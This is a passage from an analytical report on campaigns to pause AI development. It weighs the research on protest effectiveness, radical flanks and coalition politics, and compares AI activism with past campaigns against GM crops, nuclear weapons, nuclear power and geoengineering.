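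A moratorium on new data centres shows how this could happen.

| Partner | Why it might support a moratorium | What might satisfy it | What happens to frontier training then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Water, land and electricity bills | The developer builds elsewhere | It moves |
| Climate groups | Emissions and water use | Clean power and less use of fresh water | It continues |
| Nurses' and teachers' unions | AI replaces or supervises their members | Stronger contracts | It continues |
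| Conservative populists | Subsidies and decisions made without local consent | A local vote and no tax breaks | It continues wherever voters agree |
| Safety campaigners | New computing power makes more capable models possible | An enforced halt to frontier training | It stops |

Safety campaigners have the most to lose from partners making separate deals, because every other partner can get what it wants while companies go on training larger models. But the others could also lose out if safety groups left the coalition once governments agreed to halt frontier training. Existing models would still need data centres, hospitals could still use them to replace nurses, and illustrators would still be competing with models trained on their work.

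Whether a moratorium slows training depends mainly on how much territory it covers. In an invented example, a company has ten data centres, plans four more, and needs the capacity of three for its next training run. If two towns refuse new data centres, the company builds in two others and trains on schedule. If the whole country stops building, the company can still train on schedule by diverting three existing centres from serving customers, who then get a slower or more expensive service. The run after that might need the capacity of 12, more than the company has, and only then would the moratorium cause a delay.

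A national moratorium would therefore slow later models more than the next one, unless the company could build the missing data centres abroad. Da Rui and Fournes say that a pause works only if companies cannot train outside a treaty's jurisdiction, and companies can move to another county much more easily than to another country. Still, if enough places refuse data centres, suitable sites with spare electricity will become scarce and expensive, and voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local measures in November 2026. Nobody has yet shown that local bans have delayed a frontier model.

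Partners could make it harder for opponents to split them with separate concessions by agreeing in advance on what would end the moratorium. The federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez does this by keeping its ban in place until several laws are passed, so cheap electricity alone would not lift it. But each condition also gives someone a reason not to join. Humans First says it does not want to stop data centres, so it would find it hard to support the bill.

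A vaguer aim avoids this difficulty. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, has attracted more than 50 organisations with the aim of making AI "safe, democratized, and fair". Its work includes designing its own AI systems. An organisation that wants to build better AI and one that wants to halt frontier training can both belong, though they may struggle to agree on the text of a bill.

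### A coalition inside PauseAI

The same tension exists inside safety groups. The founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half of recruits care much less about extinction than about other harms, and he saw a real risk that PauseAI would simply become "an anti-AI vehicle". His guess covers people who join a small chapter, not those who stay and do the work.

The Australian chapter accepts these recruits but keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, even when someone raises data centres. Another commenter said this differed from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain and asked whether the Australians could advise the British. The French chapter took a third approach and ran a campaign about jobs, which attracted six partner organisations and was meant to lead people on to the larger danger.

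The Australian method protects the demand, but a volunteer who joined because of a data centre may not stay long in a group that changes the subject whenever she mentions it. If such people left, PauseAI would lose experience as well as members, because some of them have campaigned before. For example, one volunteer suggested investment guidelines that would take account of companies' contributions to catastrophic risk. When the national chapters discussed the idea at a meeting, a representative who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies might set up a sham consortium to exploit it, and gave examples from greenwashing.

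## Does protest change policy, and when does disruption backfire?

Protests can change votes and sometimes laws, but the best evidence comes from marches far larger than any about AI. Disruptive protest often makes people dislike the protesters, but it does less harm to their cause and sometimes helps calmer groups. Violence by protesters has a much worse record.

### Why a big crowd proves little

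Suppose 50,000 people march for a law in one city and 500 in another, and only the first city's representative votes for it. The march may have persuaded her, but her city probably had many voters who already wanted the law, so she might have voted for it without the march.

Researchers can't randomly choose where a national movement protests, but rain is a close substitute. It keeps people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day has nothing to do with local politics. If two places usually have the same chance of rain and only one gets wet on the day of a protest, the average later difference between them, across many such pairs, is probably due to the protest.

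*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to the Tea Party, whose first large national rallies took place on 15 April 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, in more than 500 places. The study compared 2,758 counties, counting a county as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch fell that day. It adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain, region, demographics and past voting. Rain roughly halved attendance, and dry counties later differed from rainy ones in other ways.

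| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers, July 2010 | About 13 per cent more |
| Attendance at the next year's rallies | Roughly double |
| Donations to a Tea Party political committee, 2010 | About 14 per cent more |
| Residents who strongly supported the Tea Party, October 2010 | About 6 percentage points more |
| Republican share of the vote for the House, 2010 | 1.55 percentage points more |
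| Representatives' votes in Congress, 2010 | About one more conservative vote out of 24 |

The same data give an estimate of how many Republican votes each protester added. Rain lowered the share of the population that protested by 0.082 percentage points, and the share that voted Republican the next year by 1.04 points. Dividing the second by the first gives about 12.7 votes per protester, close to the paper's own estimate of 12.6. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 votes to 21.

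The division is valid only if rain affected votes solely by keeping protesters at home. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may also have reduced press coverage directly, in which case the estimate includes some votes that were due to coverage rather than turnout at the protests. But rainy and dry counties had voted alike in 2008, and when the researchers repeated the test with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no date produced an overall effect as large.

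The most useful finding for organisers is that the effect lasted. It should have faded as politicians got better information if they had only taken the crowds as a sign of what voters already thought. The paper's explanation is that people met at the rallies and kept working together. Other researchers found supporting evidence in interviews, which showed that many local Tea Party groups began with organisers who had first met at a protest. If that explanation is right, the discussion tables after the February 2026 march in London may have mattered more than the photographs of the march.

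The small size of AI protests is the main obstacle to applying this to AI. On average, about 0.16 per cent of a county's population joined the Tea Party rallies. The same share of Britain's population would be about 110,000 people, but the London march drew about 300. At 12.6 votes per protester, the march would add about 3,800 votes, or fewer than six in each parliamentary constituency. Tea Party supporters also had an obvious party to vote for, whereas no major British party proposes to pause AI.

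### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests held in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He argues that protesters can get a subject into the news, but that their tactics affect what reporters think the subject is. Coverage tended to focus on civil rights when police or white mobs attacked peaceful protesters, but shifted towards riots and crime when protesters started the violence.

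Civil rights campaigners often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma in Alabama partly because television stations were nearby. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent by the middle of 1963, then fell almost as fast. If AI campaigners achieved a similar rise in public concern, they might have only months to turn it into a law.

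Wasow measured the effect on votes by comparing similar counties, counting a county as exposed if a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. By then the Democrats were the party of civil rights. In a county that was 90 per cent white, nearby peaceful protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, and nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

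He then used rainfall to check the result for violence. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all within a week. Using rainfall that week, Wasow estimated that the protests reduced the Democratic vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90 per cent white. Rain earlier in April, before the assassination, or later in the month, when few protests took place, had no detectable link to the November vote. This is what one would expect if the violence, not the weather, moved voters.

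Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without those protests, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations. Wasow assumed that violence had reduced Humphrey's vote share by about two points in the affected counties, which is close to his estimate without rainfall data and far below his estimate with it. Because the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

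The rainfall test covers only violent protest. The finding that peaceful protest helped depends on comparing similar counties, which might still have differed in ways the data do not show. That finding is probably right, but it is the weaker of the two results, and lawful campaigners are the most likely to cite it.

Both results come from a very particular conflict. Ryan Enos, a political scientist, warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and that the riots of the time were far more destructive than recent unrest. AI protesters differ even more, because they are not a persecuted minority and police are unlikely to attack them on television. They will probably get less of the sympathy that peaceful civil rights marchers won. The risk that violence will draw attention away from a movement's demands is more likely to apply to them. After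 the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane could talk about the campaigners' rhetoric rather than his company's plans.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

Activists often quote a finding by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, that governments almost always give way once 3.5 per cent of the population joins a protest at its peak. Chenoweth presented it in a 2013 talk, using a database she had built with Maria Stephan.

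The database covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), each had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a regime, not just reform it. Commons Library adds that some sought territorial independence. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. The US civil rights movement is not in the data because it did not try to bring down the government.

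Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5 per cent is about 2.4 million. That is 8,000 times the size of the February march in London, and almost 5,000 times Pull the Plug's higher count of 500 people over the whole day. In the United States the threshold is nearly 12 million people.

The 3.5 per cent threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, writes that most successful nonviolent movements never reached it. The uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part. Harvard Magazine names Brunei as a second exception. Chenoweth calls the figure a description of past movements that may be useful as a rule of thumb, and thinks organisation and leadership probably matter as much as numbers.

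The crowds behind the figure may also be a result of a government's collapse as well as a cause, because millions of people are more likely to come out when a government already looks weak. According to Commons Library, Chenoweth has warned that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once organisers deliberately aim for it, or whether it applies to campaigns for reform. A pause in AI development would be a reform, and the companies that train the models, unlike a dictator, can move their work abroad.

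Mass protest may also be getting less effective. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth suspects that movements rely too much on street demonstrations, which convey less urgency now that they are easier to assemble online. But *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) cautions that claims of a decline rest largely on descriptive patterns and smoothed trends.

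Successful movements won over people the regime depended on, and this is the part of the research that best fits AI. When Serbian protesters converged on Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on them, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. AI companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, so a resignation like Jacob Coxon's at Anthropic resembles such a defection more closely than a march does. But one resignation does not stop a company, and the comparison would be a good one only if many of his colleagues also left or refused certain work.

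### When radicals help moderates

A movement's radical flank can help its moderate groups by making them look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative when the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) provides the best experimental evidence for a positive effect. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate, participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one. They supported the moderates more when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. Extreme aims alone did not have this effect. On this evidence, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI's proposed treaty look moderate, though its blockades might.

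Willer and Feinberg also worked on three experiments that seem to show the opposite. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, because people identified less with the protesters.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure support for different things. Someone who reads about a blockade may like the movement less but its most moderate group more. This could help the moderates get a meeting with a minister, but also make the minister less eager to be seen giving the movement what it wants.

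*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments in which participants read invented newspaper articles about protests. In one experiment, about a dispute over sustainable food at a British university (485 participants), the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In the other, about fracking in the United States (455 participants), it reduced support for the radicals. Both results would suit a moderate group, but only the food experiment showed a gain in its support.

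A real protest is a harder test, because newspapers do not always explain who belongs to which group. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. But the researchers could not randomly choose who heard about the protest, so people who were already warming to environmental causes may have paid more attention to the news.

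Just Stop Oil does not seem to have turned people against its cause. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, which combines media analysis with opinion surveys, found that the group got a great deal of coverage without turning the public or policymakers against net zero policies. The group's effect on support for the climate movement, and on how harshly the state treats protesters, was less clear. When it announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, the group said it had won its demand for no new oil and gas licences in the North Sea. A Labour government had adopted that policy after winning an election, but it is hard to say how much the protests contributed.

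Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, is a similar case. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the campaign had greatly raised the profile of home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won real changes in policy. Energy prices also rose steeply soon after the protests, which gave ministers a separate reason to care about insulation. Rogers also co-wrote the Just Stop Oil study, so her account of Insulate Britain is not independent support for that study's findings.

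All of this evidence depends on people being able to tell moderates from radicals. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed. AI safety has no group that well known, and few voters could explain how PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race differ. Leicht's worry about blame therefore has some merit.

### Blockades and interruptions over AI

Michaël Trazzi gave Transformer the basic argument for disruption. He thought a company could ignore a one-day protest, and that the way to pressure it was "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". His own fast was legal, but Stop AI's members apply similar reasoning to blockades.

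Stop AI's best-known blockade, in February 2025, ended with the arrest of Guido Reichstadter and two others. Prosecutions over its protests gave the group another chance at publicity. Transformer reports that someone from San Francisco's public defender's office jumped on stage at an event with Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 for blocking OpenAI's entrance. There is no sign that the blockades changed the company's plans.

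Pull the Plug's disruption takes fewer resources and is aimed more at an online audience. In September 2026 one of its members climbed on a chair at a crowded AI conference in London and made a speech about the people in charge of the technology. The clip got 153,000 likes on Instagram, about 500 per member, and the Washington Post covered it. At the Nvidia executive's dinner that autumn, the activists filmed themselves unfurling a banner and shouting as people wrestled them out of the room, then posted an edited version. One of them, a bartender who had never taken direct action, said she wanted to show others that they did not have to feel powerless.

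These stunts probably cause less resentment than blocking a motorway, because conference guests lose only a few minutes of a speech, while a driver stuck on the M25 may miss a hospital appointment. We can therefore learn little about this kind of protest from the experiments on extreme tactics. The 153,000 likes aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind either, since many of those viewers may have agreed already.

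Maxime Fournes of PauseAI expects direct action to provoke "an immune response" from society and to let AI companies dismiss campaigners as criminals. The research partly supports him, because people tend to like disruptive protesters less. But PauseAI is the sort of moderate group that gained support in the experiments, so it might benefit from Pull the Plug's tactics if people could see that the two groups were separate. Their joint marches make that harder to see.

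### Threats and attacks

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices after Stop AI warned that one of its own senior members might attack the company's staff. This is the most serious known threat from within the movement. Stop AI's warning leaves no doubt about the man's link to the group, but no published verdict has tested the allegation about what he intended to do. Stop AI denounced him, and its warning may have prevented an attack, but the warning also ensured that reporters would connect the threat with the group.

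Transformer reports that the man had also organised a protest with PauseAI in 2024. PauseAI US responded to the threat by saying that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. These statements could both be true, since he may have worked with PauseAI before Stop AI existed. Groups in small movements often have past ties like these, and adopting a better code of conduct cannot undo them.

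The publicly known facts do not show a connection between an organised campaign and the petrol bomb attack on Altman's home in April 2026, although some coverage called the attacker a protester. Posts in the suspect's name about Yudkowsky and Soares's book may indicate what the suspect had been reading, but they do not show that any group planned or encouraged the attack. PauseAI condemned it.

Other attacks had less to do with extinction. That same month someone fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for data centres. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Far-left or anarchist groups have claimed attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. The extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano thinks more people could turn to violence if governments do not meet demands for AI accountability.

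Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism who had publicly supported Stop AI, warned earlier in 2025 that people who believed AI could end humanity might begin to talk about using force. Almost any act can look justified if the alternative is extinction. But attacking one company would not remove the threat, because its competitors could continue. If Wasow's findings apply here, an attack would also make the public more interested in security than in the attacker's cause.

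Some groups have acted against violent language as well as violence. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement, then quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. No group can expel someone from the movement, and Sherman later started his own organisation to warn the public about extinction.

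No published survey appears to compare opinion of AI safety groups before and after the November threat or the April attack. In September 2026, British lawmakers supported a ban on superintelligence, but this is only indirect evidence, because by then the Hugging Face attack had given politicians a strong new reason to worry about AI. The violence may have done no damage, or it may have done some that the later alarm about AI concealed.

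## Have campaigns stopped or slowed a technology before?

Campaigners helped to keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of most European fields, to close Germany's nuclear power stations and to stop a geoengineering experiment before it began. In the 1980s, anti-nuclear campaigners changed how Ronald Reagan talked about nuclear weapons, though historians dispute how far they changed his policy. None of these technologies had both the commercial and the military value of AI, so the cases are better evidence of how campaigns work than of whether a pause is achievable.

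### Choosing a fair comparison

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies spread no matter what people do to stop them. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually stopped resisting.

Charlie Harrison, who studied protests against technology during a summer research project, disagreed with Suleyman in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. He pointed out that lone inventors developed printing and electricity, whereas a few very rich companies are developing frontier AI during a rivalry between the United States and China. He also thought a delay could be worthwhile even if the technology eventually arrived, and Suleyman's examples of failure include delays of centuries.

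Harrison looked instead for technologies whose developers had similar motives and whose opponents had similar fears. The table compares four of them with AI on five points that affect how hard a technology is to stop. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Visible harm | Developers | Ease of checking a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | Some incidents, no catastrophe | A handful, mostly American and Chinese | Hard: data centres are visible, but what runs in them is not |
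| GM crops | High | Low | None proven | Three firms with about half the market | Easy: a laboratory can test a seed |
| Nuclear weapons | Modest | Very high | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Two governments with most of the weapons | Fairly easy for tests and missiles, harder for production |
| Nuclear power | High | Some | Several reactor accidents | Energy companies in many countries | Easy: nobody can hide a power station |
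| Geoengineering experiments | Low so far | Low | None | A few research teams | Easy for a large project, hard for a small balloon |

The small number of AI developers seems to be the only factor in campaigners' favour. AI's military value makes governments reluctant to stop first, as they were with nuclear weapons. Its commercial value also gives companies a reason to lobby for it, as they did for GM crops.

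In 2023 Harrison found the size of the AI lobby somewhat reassuring. Biotechnology companies had spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and he doubted that AI companies were spending at that rate. He warned that this could change quickly, and it did. Leading the Future's main super PAC alone had raised about $76 million by October 2026, a little over a year after its launch.

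### GM crops in Europe

Harrison's other study, *Go Mobilize*, examines the campaign against GM crops. Its history is more reliable than its lessons for AI. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians who knew the subject, but for the lessons he spent only about ten more hours on research into social movements. He also disclosed that he had joined several AI protests.

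The campaigners wanted governments to stop approving GM crops and shops to stop selling food made from them. They opposed an industry whose global sales of GM seed rose from roughly $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and whose best-known company, Monsanto, was worth more than $25 billion.

Activists had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, when most people did not know what they were. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, during the scare over mad cow disease, a cattle illness that people could catch from beef. In February 1997 the world learned of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Neither had anything to do with GM crops, but newspapers became more hostile to the technology and campaigners stepped up their protests. Between 1996 and 1999 the share of people opposed to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent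 in Britain.

Governments and shops soon followed. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, under pressure from Friends of the Earth, and the other big chains had done the same by the spring of 1999. That June, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began an unofficial moratorium of several years. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

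Harrison gives much of the credit to the way the EU made decisions. A country could act alone, and a few determined governments could block approvals for everyone, so campaigners did not have to persuade all of Europe at once. Once national rules differed, companies wanted common European rules, even strict ones. Campaigners also had allies in national governments, including Green parties and some Christian Democrats.

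Some activists destroyed crops in companies' test fields, often in secret because they aimed to raise costs rather than attract attention. Guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but sabotage was probably not the only cause, because companies had less reason to test crops they could no longer sell.

Harrison found no protests against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups got plenty of coverage with stunts such as occupying Monsanto's headquarters in superhero costumes. This is the most encouraging part of this history for the AI safety movement, whose marches draw hundreds.

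The strongest rival explanation is that mad cow disease had destroyed trust in food regulators, and that shoppers had little to lose by rejecting GM products. GM food was slightly cheaper at best, and supermarkets could buy other ingredients. A decade of campaigning before 1996 had also achieved very little. But the disease does not explain why the public became angry about an unrelated technology, or why supermarkets gave in within about a year of one another. Campaigners probably directed a general loss of trust at GM food in particular.

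Their victory was also limited to Europe, which kept GM crops out of its fields while American farmers planted them on a huge scale. That could satisfy a European who did not want to eat GM food, but someone who fears extinction from AI would gain little from keeping superintelligence out of Europe if an American company built it.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, and several peace groups published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes her four-year plan for the campaign to win over peace groups, then large organisations such as churches and unions, then the wider public, before entering electoral politics.

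Local votes spread the idea of a nuclear freeze. In November 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont endorsed it. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate had the chance to vote on the freeze, and it passed in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote. In California, Reagan's home state, it passed by only 52 per cent to 48.

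Reagan's arms build-up frightened people, as did officials who spoke as if the United States could fight and win a nuclear war. No accident prompted the protests. On 12 June 1982 a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Wittner puts it at nearly a million people, while a photo caption in Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, gives about 750,000.

The Reagan White House opposed the nuclear freeze campaign more actively than it admitted. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* uses papers from the Reagan Library to show that officials set up a group to oppose the freeze, telephoned the governor of Wisconsin before that state's vote and placed articles in newspapers. One aide advised adopting the "freeze language", arguing that the administration could not otherwise win over any significant part of the movement. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative,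 a proposed missile shield that let him promise safety from nuclear war without agreeing to a freeze.

Congress was friendlier but did little more. Members introduced freeze resolutions before the campaign had built the local strength its plan called for, and amendments then weakened the resolutions. The House passed a non-binding version in May 1983, and the following week Congress authorised money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984 Reagan easily beat Walter Mondale, a Democrat who had endorsed the freeze.

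The two governments never negotiated the freeze that Forsberg had proposed. Historians disagree about how the movement affected Reagan. In April 1982, soon after the first resolution reached Congress, he began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war and told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue". In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev to scrap a whole class of missiles.

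Wittner treats the second remark as a response to protest. It could equally refer to relations with Moscow, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that September. Wittner has better evidence that protest influenced Gorbachev, who often met Western peace campaigners and said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations.

Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*, also argues that campaigners helped shift the two governments from limiting nuclear weapons to reducing them. Griffith (2025), in a review of the book, thinks that she exaggerates and that Reagan got the treaty by rejecting the movement's advice. Throughout the talks, Reagan wanted to eliminate medium-range missiles, not freeze them. He also stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe, the step campaigners most opposed, and later traded them away for the removal of Soviet ones.

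The timing gives Griffith some support. Wittner writes in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that West European leaders were pressing Reagan to resume missile talks in early 1981, over a year before the New York rally. But those leaders faced protests at home, so this is stronger evidence against the importance of the American campaign than against the importance of protest in general.

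Many accounts of the freeze also come from people who took part in it. Peterson complains that former members' memoirs dominate its history, and argues that the movement failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when he signed the treaty. Reagan's supporters credit his military build-up with winning the Cold War.

The papers of Reagan's staff show how much the campaign worried them, so it probably made him change his language and want talks sooner. There is much less evidence that it shaped the treaty. AI campaigners could likewise influence politicians' language but not their policies. Three chief executives have already called for "pacing" AI development, and a politician could adopt that word while approving every new data centre.

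### Nuclear power

Campaigners against nuclear power wanted governments to stop building reactors and close the existing ones. Energy companies opposed them, as did governments that valued electricity made without imported oil and gas. It is unusually hard to tell what the protests achieved, because reactors were also expensive and some had accidents.

In the United States, cost is a strong rival explanation for why reactors were cancelled. Electricity companies were already cancelling them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. But protest and cost were partly linked, since objections and stricter safety rules could delay a reactor while its owners kept paying interest. Companies' decisions also affected protest. Between 1960 and 1995, protest tended to grow after a company cancelled a proposed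 American reactor, as activists pressed their advantage, and to fade once a company decided to finish one. Simply counting protests and cancellations could therefore make protest look like the cause of cancellations that came before it.

The causes are easier to separate in Germany. Anti-nuclear activists helped found the Green party, which governed with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005 and agreed to a slow phase-out of nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that this extension was worth around €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies, so the reactors were not being closed for losing money.

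In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant. Huge protests followed in Germany, and Merkel's party was at risk of losing state elections to the Greens. She suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes, appointed a commission, and accepted its advice to phase out nuclear power. The last reactors closed in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices.

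The accident explains why Merkel changed her mind that month, but not why Germany reacted so differently from France, which saw the same news and kept its reactors. A plausible reason is Germany's strong Green party, since the movement had spent three decades turning opposition into votes and was ready when the accident came. However, France also depended far more on nuclear electricity, which may also explain the difference.

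Merkel could close German reactors without asking any other country to do the same, because power stations elsewhere did not make the decision pointless. A German pause on AI, however, would be pointless if a company abroad trained a superintelligence.

### A geoengineering experiment in Sweden

The campaigners who stopped SCoPEx (the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) acted much earlier in a technology's development. Researchers at Harvard wanted to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight. As a first step, they planned to test their equipment in northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles.

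That February, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people, demanded that Harvard cancel the project. (Harrison dates their letter to 2022, but this must be a mistake, because the delay that followed was due to end in 2022.) They said the technology carried a risk of catastrophe and would weaken the case for cutting emissions. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold. The test never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

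The opposing interests were weak. Billionaires and private foundations had paid for much of the research, but no company stood to lose sales, and the university had a reputation to protect. Reporters had a simple story about an Indigenous people resisting a rich American institution backed by Bill Gates. The planned flight was the trigger event, although it would have done almost no physical harm. The campaigners objected to what the research might lead to, which is also the main objection to training more capable AI models.

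Harrison infers the letter's influence mainly from its timing, but the advisory committee was already reviewing the flight and might have delayed it anyway. Timing could also mislead in the case of SPICE, a similar British project. More than 50 organisations signed a letter against it in 2011 and it was cancelled the following spring, but its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent application.

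Even a successful campaign of this kind does not stop everyone. University researchers had become cautious, but in 2022 a small American start-up, Make Sunsets, released particles from balloons in Mexico. A researcher in Britain also carried out secret experiments in October 2021 and September 2022, with equipment that cost under $1,000.

Harrison concludes that campaigners have the most influence while universities still lead a field, which for AI would have meant the 2010s. Although nobody has built a superintelligence yet, a ban may come too late to count as early restraint, because the companies that would have to obey it have already invested enormous sums in systems that might lead to one.

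### Do these cases flatter campaigners?

Harrison chose technologies that protesters might have helped to restrain, then estimated how much the protests had affected each outcome. For GM crops, he estimated that protest raised the chance of a European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. If the chance would otherwise have been 20 per cent, protest raised it to between 50 and 70 per cent.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
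|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| SCoPEx cancelled | 30 to 60 |
| GM moratorium in Europe | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20 to 40 |
| German nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| SPICE cancelled | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5 to 25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's shift | 5 to 15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
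| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs | 1 to 10 |

Harrison spent only a few hours on each case except GM, so these are informed guesses. The list includes no campaign that clearly failed, such as the opposition to IVF, so it can show how some campaigns won but not how often campaigns win.

An invented example shows how studying only successful campaigns can mislead. Suppose 100 campaigns try to stop a technology and ten succeed, eight of them after a trigger event. Someone who studied only those ten would think that a trigger event nearly guarantees success. But if 45 of the 90 failed campaigns also had one, then only eight of the 53 campaigns with a trigger event succeeded, or about 15 per cent. That is still much better than the two out of 47, or 4 per cent, that succeeded without one.

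Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest*, avoided part of this problem by following American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995, through good years and bad. He found that they had little if any effect on policy. To have an effect, they seemed to need protest, political allies and favourable public opinion at the same time. *Social Protest and Policy Change*, which extends this research to Italy and Switzerland, found that this combination had an effect for movements whose issues did not seriously threaten people in power. A pause in AI development would threaten some of the world's richest companies and, in many officials' eyes, national security.

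This approach can understate a movement that changes policy once in twenty years, because that one change may barely show up in yearly figures even if it was important. The political scientist David Meyer similarly describes nuclear weapons policy as a subject that experts control most of the time and the public enters only occasionally. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunity*, adds that parties, the press, interest groups and public opinion also affect policy, which makes a movement's own effect hard to isolate.

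Giugni's results and Harrison's cases conflict less than they first appear to. GM campaigners had all three of Giugni's conditions after 1996. The freeze campaign drew huge crowds and averaged 72 per cent support in 1983 polls, but its opponents controlled the White House and the Senate, and it failed to win a freeze.

### What if the campaigners were wrong?

Some of these victories now look like mistakes. A commenter on *Go Mobilize* objected that almost all the people who know most about plant biology think Europe regulated GM crops too strictly. Harrison agreed that it had, and said he should perhaps have stated the scientific consensus that the crops are safe. Many people also regret Germany's nuclear phase-out, because the country closed low-carbon reactors while it was still burning coal.

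Campaigners can still learn tactics from these cases, even where they reject the aims. But the examples also show that what helps a campaign win has little to do with whether it is right. Mad cow disease turned Europeans against GM crops, although it provided no evidence about them. An AI scandal could likewise win support for a pause from people who had heard no good argument for one.

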